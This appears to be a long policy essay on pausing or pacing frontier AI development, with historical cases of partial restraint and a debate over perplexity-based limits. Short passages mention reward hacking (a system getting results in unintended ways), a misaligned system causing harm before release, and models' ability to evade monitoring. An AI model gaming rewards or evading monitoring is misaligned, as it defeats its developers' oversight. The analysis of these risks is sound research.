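The 29% figure also depends on the leader's finished system ending the danger from the follower, perhaps by defending against it. If the follower stays dangerous until it finishes its own system, the pause lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%. But if the follower adopts half of the leader's safety advances, the same pause lowers it from 94% to 47%. Leaders who hold back may therefore do much more good by publishing what they learn about safety, even if they keep their methods for building more capable systems secret.

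### Whether the lead passes to less careful developers

*We're not ready*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the concern that campaigning for a pause might produce a partial one that binds developers in only some countries. The developers that continue could be the less careful ones. Amodei expects projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party to take the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent.

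One reply is that the leaders could adopt most safety measures without losing their position. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, from the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimated in late 2025 that the United States had ten times China's computing power, equivalent to a lead of one to two years. It put the effect of concrete safety demands on the race at perhaps 1–2%. This is a good argument for testing and security rules, but not for stopping for a year. The measured lags also suggest that the computing advantage is worth less than one to two years.

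Bauschard questions how much a lead matters. A lead on benchmarks can disappear with the next release, and it doesn't supply the factories, energy or trained staff that a country would need to turn AI into military power. China might also see an overwhelming American lead as a reason to act before that lead becomes permanent. These points weaken the military case for staying ahead, but the safety concern remains because a careless developer can cause a catastrophe without dominating anyone.

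In Gan's scenario, the leader can raise the total risk by slowing down too much. Suppose it uses a quarter of its computing power for safety research throughout. If it uses another 5%, a tenth of the usual share, to make systems more capable, the total risk is 41%. If it uses only 0.85%, barely enough to stay ahead, its own system becomes safer but takes almost four years to finish. The follower runs dangerous systems of its own for much of that time, and the total risk rises to 67%.

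The leader can gain more time for caution by guarding its methods. Halving the rate of copying lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to about 15. If the leader pauses for that whole time, the risk falls from 29% to 18%.

### Unused computing power

Another objection is that a pause only stores up progress. Chips keep improving during the pause, so developers can train much larger systems as soon as it ends. This stored-up potential is called *overhang*. *Pause For Thought*, also from Astral Codex Ten, describes six months of gradual progress arriving as one giant jump. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* argues that the longer a pause lasts, the larger the jump is likely to be.

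The size of the jump depends on how much of the missed progress developers can recover. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* contrasts two simple possibilities. A developer that resumes might quickly catch up to where it would have been, or it might continue at its old rate from where it stopped. The outcome would probably fall between the two. Full recovery is unlikely because developers learn from each large training run how to do the next one, and because AI products bring in money, staff and data. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* adds that a pause would also reduce investment and the number of people entering the field, so chips would not be the only bottleneck when the pause ended.

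Critics of restraint can't give full weight to both the objection that a pause creates an overhang and the objection that a developer that pauses loses its lead. Overhang is a serious problem only if the developer can quickly recover the progress it missed, and in that case it loses little of its lead. A developer that can't catch up quickly does lose its lead, but there is little risk of a sudden jump in capabilities.

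History offers little support for a large jump after restrictions end. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* looked for cases and found none. A follow-up in the discussion of that post found a possible exception in the tonnage of the American navy between the world wars, and perhaps the Italian navy, but not in the navies of the other great powers. AI could still be different, since developers can start using new chips much faster than a country can build warships.

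A jump in capabilities after a pause might not raise the risk. A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), separates the danger of running a model, which builds up every month, from the danger of moving to a stronger one. After a pause, a developer with more chips gets through the later stages faster and spends less time running each dangerous model. A 12-month pause at the start of the paper's scenario therefore lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, even if safety research makes no progress. This result assumes that moving to stronger models twice as fast at most doubles the danger per month. People who fear overhang think a sudden jump is worse than that, because nobody has time to notice problems along the way. If they are right, the pause could raise the risk.

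The danger also depends on how the restriction ends. AI Impacts notes that stored-up computing power matters only if developers evade a limit or governments lift it suddenly. A limit that rises gradually would release the extra capability in smaller steps.

### When to spend a lead

A developer can use up its lead only once. AI Impacts argues that time is more useful closer to the arrival of dangerous models, when researchers have more powerful models to study and a clearer idea of what the dangerous ones will look like. A leading developer that stopped in 2023 might have had no lead left in 2026.

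Gan's calculations favour pausing earlier in the 18-month scenario, because safety knowledge gained at the start makes every later model safer. If the developer has no rival, a year's pause at the start cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%, and no later start does better. A pause that starts in about the last five weeks raises the risk, because the developer keeps a very dangerous model during the pause and there is little later risk left to reduce.

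The best time to pause is later if stronger models make safety research more productive and early findings become outdated. If research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of the early knowledge is lost, the best time is about month nine. But waiting until then lowers the risk by only three percentage points more than pausing at the start.

These results are compatible with Amodei's 2023 view, because the scenario begins with AI that can already automate much of its own development. But they count against saving the whole lead for the last moment. Three quarters of the danger in the scenario comes in the final three months, and a developer that doesn't know exactly where the dangerous level is could easily wait too long. It could also lose its lead before using it if someone steals its model.

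### When partial restraint makes things worse

Slowing down can raise the risk if nobody learns anything useful in the extra time. In Gan's scenario, a steady slowdown that adds a year to development raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points if safety research produces no knowledge, because the developer takes the same steps to stronger models but runs each one for longer.

Restraint that takes effect late can be harmful even when safety research works. Suppose a government makes the leader slow down whenever its monthly risk reaches a fixed ceiling. The rule mainly affects the last stages, when systems are most dangerous. If the leader were alone, the rule would cut its risk from 75% to 65%. With a follower in the race, the rule raises the total risk from 80% to 97%, because the follower has time to build systems almost as capable as the leader's, with less safety knowledge.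 Requiring the leader to do its research with older models also raises the total risk, to 87%.

Restraint can also backfire by changing which developer finishes first. Suppose the first system finished determines the outcome for everyone, and the leader's system would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe and the follower's 40%. If the leader holds back so long that the follower finishes first, the world is safer only if the extra time cuts the follower's risk by more than half. The leader can avoid this problem by resuming in time to finish first, but it has to judge the follower's progress correctly, including any secret work.

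## Cases in which some held back and others did not

Calculations about leads and delays depend on guesses about how other developers would behave, for which past cases give some evidence. AI companies have withheld models that others soon matched. Scientists and governments have tried to limit gene editing, ozone-destroying chemicals and nuclear weapons while some people or countries went ahead. Partial restraint achieved a great deal in some of these cases and almost nothing in others.

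### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but published only a small version of it. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the company feared people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abusive posts. The small version had 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the network. OpenAI released a version with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

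Most of the groups known to be able to undermine this restriction went along with it. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and nobody had yet publicly released a full-size model. Hugging Face decided not to publish a large version. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI held back the large versions of a similar model, Grover, and the start-up AI21 published only a model about as big as those already public.

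*OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes how two master's students at Brown University with no experience in language modelling reproduced the full GPT-2 model and published it before OpenAI did. They rebuilt the training data from web pages linked on Reddit and used cloud computing worth about $50,000. They also adapted Grover's code, which made their work much easier even though Grover's developers had withheld their own large models.

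Gokaslan and colleagues argued that withholding the model achieved little because many others could replicate it, and that large language models were the best tool for countering machine-written text. The case resembles the unilateralist's curse, in which one optimist is enough to release what everyone else withholds, although here the optimists seem to have been right.

When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November, it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. Researchers had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. But the last step in the release added little to the danger. In a Cornell University survey, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for text from the August version.

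MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers thought the replications had made the withholding moot. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, whose members include OpenAI, called the staged release a useful experiment. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) calls the worry misplaced in retrospect but credits it with leading OpenAI to "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing successive models so that society can adapt to each one.

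Because so little harm followed, the GPT-2 case can't show whether partial restraint prevents harm. But it shows how quickly a restriction can fail when defeating it costs $50,000, even if most of the capable groups cooperate. Reproducing today's best models costs far more, so the example applies better to older capabilities, which many groups can afford to reproduce.

### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion

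OpenAI restricted the capabilities and deployment of DALL-E 2, an image generator it announced in April 2022. It filtered violent and sexual pictures out of the training data, blocked certain requests, and admitted users gradually from a waiting list.

Stability AI, a London start-up, published the weights of a comparable model, Stable Diffusion, in August 2022. Its founder estimated that training the model had taken about $600,000 worth of computing. Stability had planned to offer the model online for a short time before releasing the weights, but *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) records that the weights leaked after 12 days.

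OpenAI's waiting list had been in place for about four months when Stable Diffusion came out. OpenAI dropped the list five weeks later, crediting improvements in its safety systems, though competition may have contributed. It kept its filters on what users could generate.

Stable Diffusion also had a filter for sexual images, but users could switch it off with a small change to the code. People have since used the model, and others built from it, to make sexual images of children and of real people without their consent. OpenAI could not prevent this by filtering DALL-E 2, because anyone whose request its filters blocked could use Stable Diffusion instead. The filters probably still stopped some casual misuse, since running Stable Diffusion at home took more effort than typing into a website.

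This case applies directly to the misuse of open-weight models. It is a weaker guide to misaligned power-seeking, because the harm came from many separate abuses, none of which endangered society as a whole, though each was terrible for its victims.

### Claude Mythos Preview

The closest precedent for restricting a dangerous frontier model is Anthropic's decision on 7 April 2026 to give Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) attributes the decision largely to the model's hacking skills and says the company's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026) explains that Anthropic wanted to give the software industry time to prepare.

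OpenAI came closest to being a holdout. Its *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) announced the model's general release on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's decision. But GPT-5.5 had its own safeguards, so OpenAI did not offer the public an unrestricted system either.

Analysts disagree about whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equally capable. On the cybersecurity benchmark CyberGym, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%, according to *How good is Mythos?*, a blog post from May 2026. After pooling several such tests, the post found that Mythos Preview was 0.75 months ahead of the trend set by earlier models and GPT-5.5 was 1.36 months ahead.

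Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks and reached a different answer a month later. It estimates that Mythos Preview is seven months ahead of the trend (90% range three to thirteen months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (range one to five). Epoch AI explains that some earlier comparisons had used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview, and that both models scored close to the maximum on several older benchmarks. Its estimate deserves more weight for those reasons, although the two models' ranges overlap.

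According to the blog post, the public had to wait 16 days for a comparable model. Epoch AI's analysis implies a longer wait, with the earlier trend not reaching Mythos Preview's level until about November. Anthropic itself shortened the wait by launching Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, nine weeks after the restriction began, with filters that pass risky requests to a weaker model (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026).

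Three days later the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Free Press Journal reports that Anthropic had to suspend both models for all users until the Commerce Department lifted the controls. The version with fewer safeguards has never been open to the public, and only vetted organisations can use the newest one, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that, despite the restriction, a handful of people in a private online forum got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) adds that they used it regularly, but not for cybersecurity. If they had wanted to attack somebody, the partners' good behaviour would not have prevented it.

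No cyber catastrophe followed the release of GPT-5.5, and defenders made some use of the time. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations recorded 142% more serious software flaws in April than their 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. Anthropic's programme included up to $100 million in credits for using its models, which may explain some of the increase. Flaws have been fixed more slowly than they have been found.

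*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, treats the time open-weight models take to match the frontier as time for defenders to prepare. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months. At that rate, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview in October or early November 2026. The institute warns that past lags do not predict how soon open models will reproduce a jump this large, so it could take longer.

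One company's restraint therefore delayed general access by somewhere between two weeks and several months. Such a delay can help when defenders have a specific list of repairs to make, but it would help much less against a danger that nobody yet knows how to address.

### The pause on recombinant DNA research

In 1974 leading molecular biologists, including Paul Berg of Stanford, asked colleagues worldwide to stop some experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. *A Controversy On Tape* traces the request to a 1973 conference whose participants decided to make their concerns public. According to *Trust in Science*, the biologists wanted to stop two kinds of experiment. One would create self-copying pieces of DNA that carried antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins. The other would combine self-copying DNA with DNA from cancer-causing or other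 animal viruses.

The pause lasted about seven months, until about 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 and replaced it with precautions that depended on the danger of each experiment. There is no record of a laboratory breaking the pause, or of anyone falling ill from the research. Most of the original fears turned out to be exaggerated, and regulators later relaxed the rules.

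*Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes Francis Black of Yale, who complained at an earlier Asilomar meeting that safety precautions would reduce the number of research grants and delay progress against cancer. Black thought scientists who believed in that mission should accept some risk.

The pause was easier to keep than a pause in AI would be, for several reasons. The field was small, and its members relied on the same journals and public funders, so a scientist who went ahead could not easily have published the work or paid for more of it. Holding back delayed academic research by only a few months. Genentech, the first company to build a business on the technique, was not founded until 1976.

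Compliance weakened once the potential rewards grew. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the gene for insulin, used a piece of carrier DNA that the National Institutes of Health had not yet certified. AI developers have far more money at stake than the insulin researchers did, so Asilomar is a better precedent for AI in about 2015 than for AI now.

*Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) compares Asilomar with the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty that took effect a month after the conference. The convention had no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to sponsor it, then secretly expanded its own biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed tainted meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until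 1992. The scientists' voluntary pause held, but the binding treaty failed to restrain the Soviet Union. The scientists had little to gain by cheating and would have had to publish their work to gain anything, whereas the Soviet military could use a weapon it kept secret.

### Gene-edited children

Scientists later tried the Asilomar approach on editing human embryos. *Trust in Science*, published in 2017, points out that both debates went through the same stages: informal discussions among peers, a published call for a ban, and then a large conference. The gene-editing conference, held in Washington in December 2015, concluded that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo before researchers had resolved the safety questions and society had broadly agreed to it.

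The norm held for nearly three years. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child from an edited embryo was born later. Several foreign scientists had known about his plans but had not raised a public alarm. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China tightened its laws.

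He Jiankui exposed three children to unknown risks for little medical benefit, since doctors already had ordinary ways to keep parents from passing on HIV. But the harm was limited to those children and their families. Thousands of laboratories and fertility clinics had the equipment to do something similar, and nearly all of them held back, which still protected many children.

For AI, the case supports the premise that somebody will go ahead when many people are able to, but not the further claim that everyone else's restraint is then useless. Whether it is useless depends on whether the violation can spread. An AI system with internet access might copy itself onto other computers, whereas an edited embryo cannot copy itself into other clinics. Punishment came too late to prevent the births. It may deter the next scientist, but such deterrence requires a legal system that still works after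 the first violation.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol shows that countries can design an agreement to reduce the number of holdouts. In this 1987 treaty, governments agreed to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. Two dozen countries signed on the first day, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

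A country that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol would still have benefited from a healthier ozone layer while other countries paid for it. To discourage this, members banned trade in CFCs with non-members, and later trade in some products that contained them. They also gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply and set up a fund to pay their costs.

Trade limits work better as more countries join. Suppose a country's own share of the environmental benefit from its restraint is *b*, restraint costs it *c*, and losing all foreign trade in the affected goods would cost it *t*. If members make up a share *m* of its export market, it gains by joining when:

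b + mt > c, so m > (c − b)/t

With illustrative values of *b* = 2, *c* = 10 and *t* = 20, the country joins once members make up more than 40% of its market. Without trade limits, it would never join with these values, however many others did. The treaty also needed some countries willing to go first. The United States was one, because its government analysts had found that preventing skin cancer among Americans alone would justify the cost.

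In 2018 scientists who monitor the atmosphere reported that emissions of the banned gas CFC-11 had been rising for several years. They traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again. The illegal production probably delayed the recovery of the ozone layer only slightly.

The trade mechanism carries over to AI fairly well, because a few countries control the supply of advanced chips and some proposed AI treaties would deny chips to non-members. Other features carry over less well. Chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs at a modest extra cost, but a narrow AI system may be a poor substitute for a general one. Air samples can reveal an illegal factory thousands of miles away, but no comparable method reveals an illegal training run. The ozone layer could also withstand years of cheating before anyone noticed.

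### Nuclear non-proliferation

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons failed. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work everywhere under an international authority. The Americans would have kept their bombs until that authority was working. The Soviet Union refused, and tested its own bomb in 1949. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites Boudreaux's argument that rivals won't see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological advantage. The review also draws the more hopeful lesson that a disruptive technology can briefly make ambitious proposals politically possible, even if most of them fail.

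The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 and is still in force. Five recognised nuclear powers kept their weapons, and the other members promised not to acquire any, in return for help with civilian nuclear power and a commitment by the five to work towards disarmament. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) explains that the treaty sets out the commitments, while inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency verify compliance.

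In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine countries have them today, four of which are outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. South Africa gave up the six bombs it had built and joined the treaty in 1991. Nobody can be sure how many countries would have built weapons without the treaty. Alliances also helped, because countries such as Japan and West Germany could rely on American protection instead of building their own bombs.

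Other countries' restraint was still useful despite the holdouts, because much of the danger grows with the number of nuclear states. Nine nuclear states form 36 possible pairs of enemies, and 25 would form 300. A tenth would make the world more dangerous, but there would still be good reason for an eleventh country to hold back.

Nuclear verification was easier than verification would be for AI, though far from perfect. Producing bomb material takes large and unusual plants, and inspectors can measure how much material a declared plant handles. But after the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, had been running a secret weapons programme, and the International Atomic Energy Agency later sought wider powers. Large data centres are also hard to hide, but their chips can switch from serving customers to training a dangerous model within a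 day.

A larger difference is that the threat of retaliation can deter a government from using a nuclear weapon but does nothing to stop an AI system from acting against its developer's wishes. The treaty's record is therefore good evidence that partial adoption can limit misuse of AI by states, but much weaker evidence that it can limit misaligned power-seeking.

### What separates the cases

The cases differ in who could break the restriction, whether others would notice, what parties gave up by holding back, what happened to those who did not hold back, and how much harm one violation could do.

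| Case | Able to break the restriction | Visible to outsiders | Cost of holding back | Penalty for going ahead | Harm from one violation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | Many groups, for about $50,000 | On release | Low | None | Very small |
| DALL-E 2 | Many companies | On release | Moderate | None | Many separate abuses |
| Mythos Preview | A few frontier developers | On release | Potentially high | None at first | Uncertain |
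| Recombinant DNA | A small field | On publication | A few months' work | Lost standing and perhaps funding | Feared large, proved small |
| Gene-edited children | Thousands of laboratories and clinics | After the births | Low for most | Prison | A few children |
| CFCs | Dozens of countries | From air samples | Modest | Lost trade | Small |
| Nuclear weapons | Dozens of countries | Usually, sometimes late | High for threatened states | Sanctions, sometimes attack | Very large, but limited so far |

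Having few capable actors was neither necessary nor sufficient for a restriction to work. Dozens of countries could make CFCs and the restriction still worked, while Anthropic had only a handful of serious competitors and one released a roughly comparable model within 16 days. Penalties mattered most where holding back meant giving up a lot. The recombinant DNA pause needed no formal penalties because participants gave up so little, but many more countries would probably have stayed out of the ozone treaty without its trade limits and fund.

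None of these cases tests the claim that a single violation could destroy civilisation, because in each one people survived the violations and could respond. This is true of any recorded case, since a violation that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it. The cases are therefore evidence against a general rule that partial restraint is useless, but they can't rule out that it would be useless for some technology.

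Frontier AI shares some of the conditions less favourable to restraint. About ten developers are near the frontier, a manageable number, but they lose enough by holding back that OpenAI's pause in September 2026 lasted less than two weeks. Until governments penalise developers for going ahead, those that do lose little. Governments can change the penalties, as the ozone treaty's members did, without first settling how dangerous AI is.

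It may be harder to make violations visible. In the AI cases, outsiders could see a violation because a developer released a model, but a misaligned system can do harm before release, as happened in the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic's staff had already been using an early version of Mythos Preview for six weeks when the company announced that the model was too capable for general release.

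## Agreements among developers on common limits

A developer that slows down falls behind its rivals unless they slow down by the same amount. In the second half of 2026, leaders of several American AI companies began proposing limits that all of them could accept. By early December they had suggested ways to measure such a limit but had not agreed on one.

### What an agreement has to contain

A promise alone doesn't remove the temptation to cheat. In Armstrong and colleagues' five-team race, if every team had promised a safety level of 0.9, one that secretly cut its level by 0.01 would gain 0.0025. An expected penalty larger than that would deter it. The actual penalty would have to exceed 0.005 if a checker catches half of all cheats, and 0.025 if it catches one in ten.

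An agreement among AI developers needs a measurable limit, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a developer has crossed it. It also needs a checker who can detect a breach, and a penalty that outweighs what the offender gained. The developers have to settle in advance what would allow them to pass the limit. Few companies would sign a permanent cap, and without a stated condition the most impatient developer could declare that it was time to pass it.

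### The July letter and Amodei's three steps

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which had 1,171 signatories within a day or so. They included Amodei, Pachocki, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow them all down at once.

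In a letter, 1,134 AI staff asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI. They did not ask anyone to pause or slow down yet (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter.

The letter has none of the four parts of an agreement, but it may have made an agreement easier to reach. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, signed it because it helps establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. A company that assumes its rivals would never slow down has no reason to offer to do so itself. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

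In a September 2026 essay, Amodei proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, every frontier company would host embedded evaluators. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

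Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm it. This would limit speed, but he gave no figure for the limit. In the November sequel, he turned the plan into an outline for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. He still opposes halting training altogether, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

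### Perplexity as a common measure

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should compare their models by *perplexity*, a score for how well a model predicts text.

In pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It gives a probability to every token that could come next. To score it, testers take a text it has not seen and look up the probability *p* that it gave to each token that did come next. The negative logarithm of *p* measures the model's surprise. It is zero if the model was certain and right, and large if the model thought the token unlikely. The average surprise over all *T* tokens is the *log-perplexity*, also known as the pretraining loss:

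L = −(1/T) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T)

perplexity = e^L

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/8. The surprises are 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 2.08, so the log-perplexity is their average, 1.21, and the perplexity is about 3.4. This means the model's average uncertainty was the same as in a choice among 3.4 equally likely tokens, and a lower score is better.

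Pachocki published OpenAI's log-perplexity scores, although competitors can use them to see where the company stands. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the score was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5's uncertainty about the next token was equivalent to a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and between 0.70 and 0.68 that number would fall to about two.

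Perplexity has some advantages as a basis for limits. Models reach the top of an ordinary benchmark within a year or two, but they can keep getting better at prediction. A limit on perplexity would also account for better training methods, which a limit on computing power alone would not.

If the developers want a limit at a log-perplexity of 0.70, they may not have long to agree on it. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, published by METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. A developer at 0.76 would need almost three years to reach 0.70 at the old rate but less than five months at the new one.

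Pachocki proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other AI systems read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. This condition is better than most because it depends on safety research rather than a date. But Stanciuc (2026) notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki doesn't say where the first limit should be or when it should start.

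Eight days later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and that every frontier developer should be willing to make the same commitment. They support using perplexity as the measure. Constantin observes that they don't say what the first limit would be, who would check it or what the consequence for breaking it would be.

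### What a cap on perplexity would miss

Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He welcomes the idea of shared measures and publishes Anthropic's curve, but argues that pretraining loss would make a poor limit by itself because it leaves out whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining.

The table gives four of his examples, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports them. The last column is Anthropic's own index of capability.

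| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, yet o1 scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 has the best loss of the four OpenAI models but is less capable than o1 and o3. A cap at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the most capable model in the table. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern, with almost equal losses but scores of 130, 133 and 140.

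A cap on one kind of training also shifts developers' effort to other kinds. A company with a fixed number of chips and researchers divides them between pretraining and reinforcement learning according to which improves its models more. If it may not use a model with a lower pretraining loss, further work on lowering that loss has no immediate benefit, so it moves the chips and researchers to reinforcement learning.

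Kaplan warns that this could be more dangerous. A system rewarded for results can get them in ways its developers did not want, as the simulated boat did when it drove in circles. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, highlights another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies could spend the wait finding better ways to train and then move ahead quickly once the limit rose. This is the overhang problem again.

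In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much progress would continue under a cap by analysing 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equally good pretraining, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. A cap would therefore at most halve the speed of progress, though the plausible reduction ranges from a quarter to about two-thirds. Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to closed models, and companies under a cap would probably put more effort into reinforcement learning than these developers did.

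Halving the speed would still be valuable if everyone took part. In the earlier example, the dangerous level was 20 points above the leaders, who were gaining 14 points a year. They would reach it in 1.4 years at full speed and 2.7 years at 52% of that speed. But if a follower 7 points behind them ignored the cap and kept gaining 14 points a year, it would reach that level in 1.9 years, so a single holdout would reduce the delay from about 16 months to 6.

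A perplexity cap would probably slow developers more now than it would have a few years ago. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A cap just below GPT-4's loss would have prevented little of the progress in those years. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that progress accelerated in April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, so a cap would now restrict work that developers are actively doing.

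Laws can have the same gap. In January 2025, Caputo warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments were writing rules that assumed AI would become more capable through larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to other methods.

### Why the companies' scores cannot be compared

OpenAI and Anthropic calculate their losses on different texts and in different units. OpenAI uses code from its own codebase. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that readers can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights, because each company uses its own data. Repetitive code is much easier for any model to predict than a novel.

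Loss per token isn't directly comparable between companies because each splits text into tokens in its own way. Suppose two models predict a page equally well, each with a total loss of 120. If one splits the page into 120 tokens and the other into 160, their losses per token are 1.00 and 0.75. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, writes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word. A simple limit on loss per token would therefore stop Anthropic at a lower level of skill than OpenAI. OpenAI employees replied that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal and that adjusting for the difference wasn't hard.

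They seem to be right about the adjustment. Testers can divide the total surprise by the number of characters instead of tokens and give every model the same text. Ivanov also corrected for differences in tokens and found that using code, web pages or a mixture as the test text made little difference.

Cheating is harder to rule out. Companies usually want their models to score well on tests, but under a cap they would want a worse score. Ivanov gives the example of a model that assigns zero probability to any token containing the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Davidmanheim thinks pretraining perplexity is still harder to game than most alternatives, unless a company deliberately sabotages its score. In a comment on the same post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that a company could easily raise perplexity while hardly harming the abilities it cares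 about. A checker would have to examine how the company trained the model as well as the model's score.

Stein-Perlman would prefer to limit computing power, which both pretraining and reinforcement learning need. A compute cap would be harder to avoid by switching methods, but it would allow more capable models as algorithms improved. Kaplan would combine measures of general capability, of a model's ability to evade monitoring, and of how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds measures of how well people oversee AI agents and how a company divides its computing power. Measuring that division would reveal a shift from pretraining to reinforcement learning. But with several measures, companies would have to agree on several limits instead of one.

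Sharing scores without agreeing on a limit could make the race more dangerous, since teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model take more risks when they know one another's capabilities. Sharing scores helps mainly as a step towards an agreement.

### Who would check

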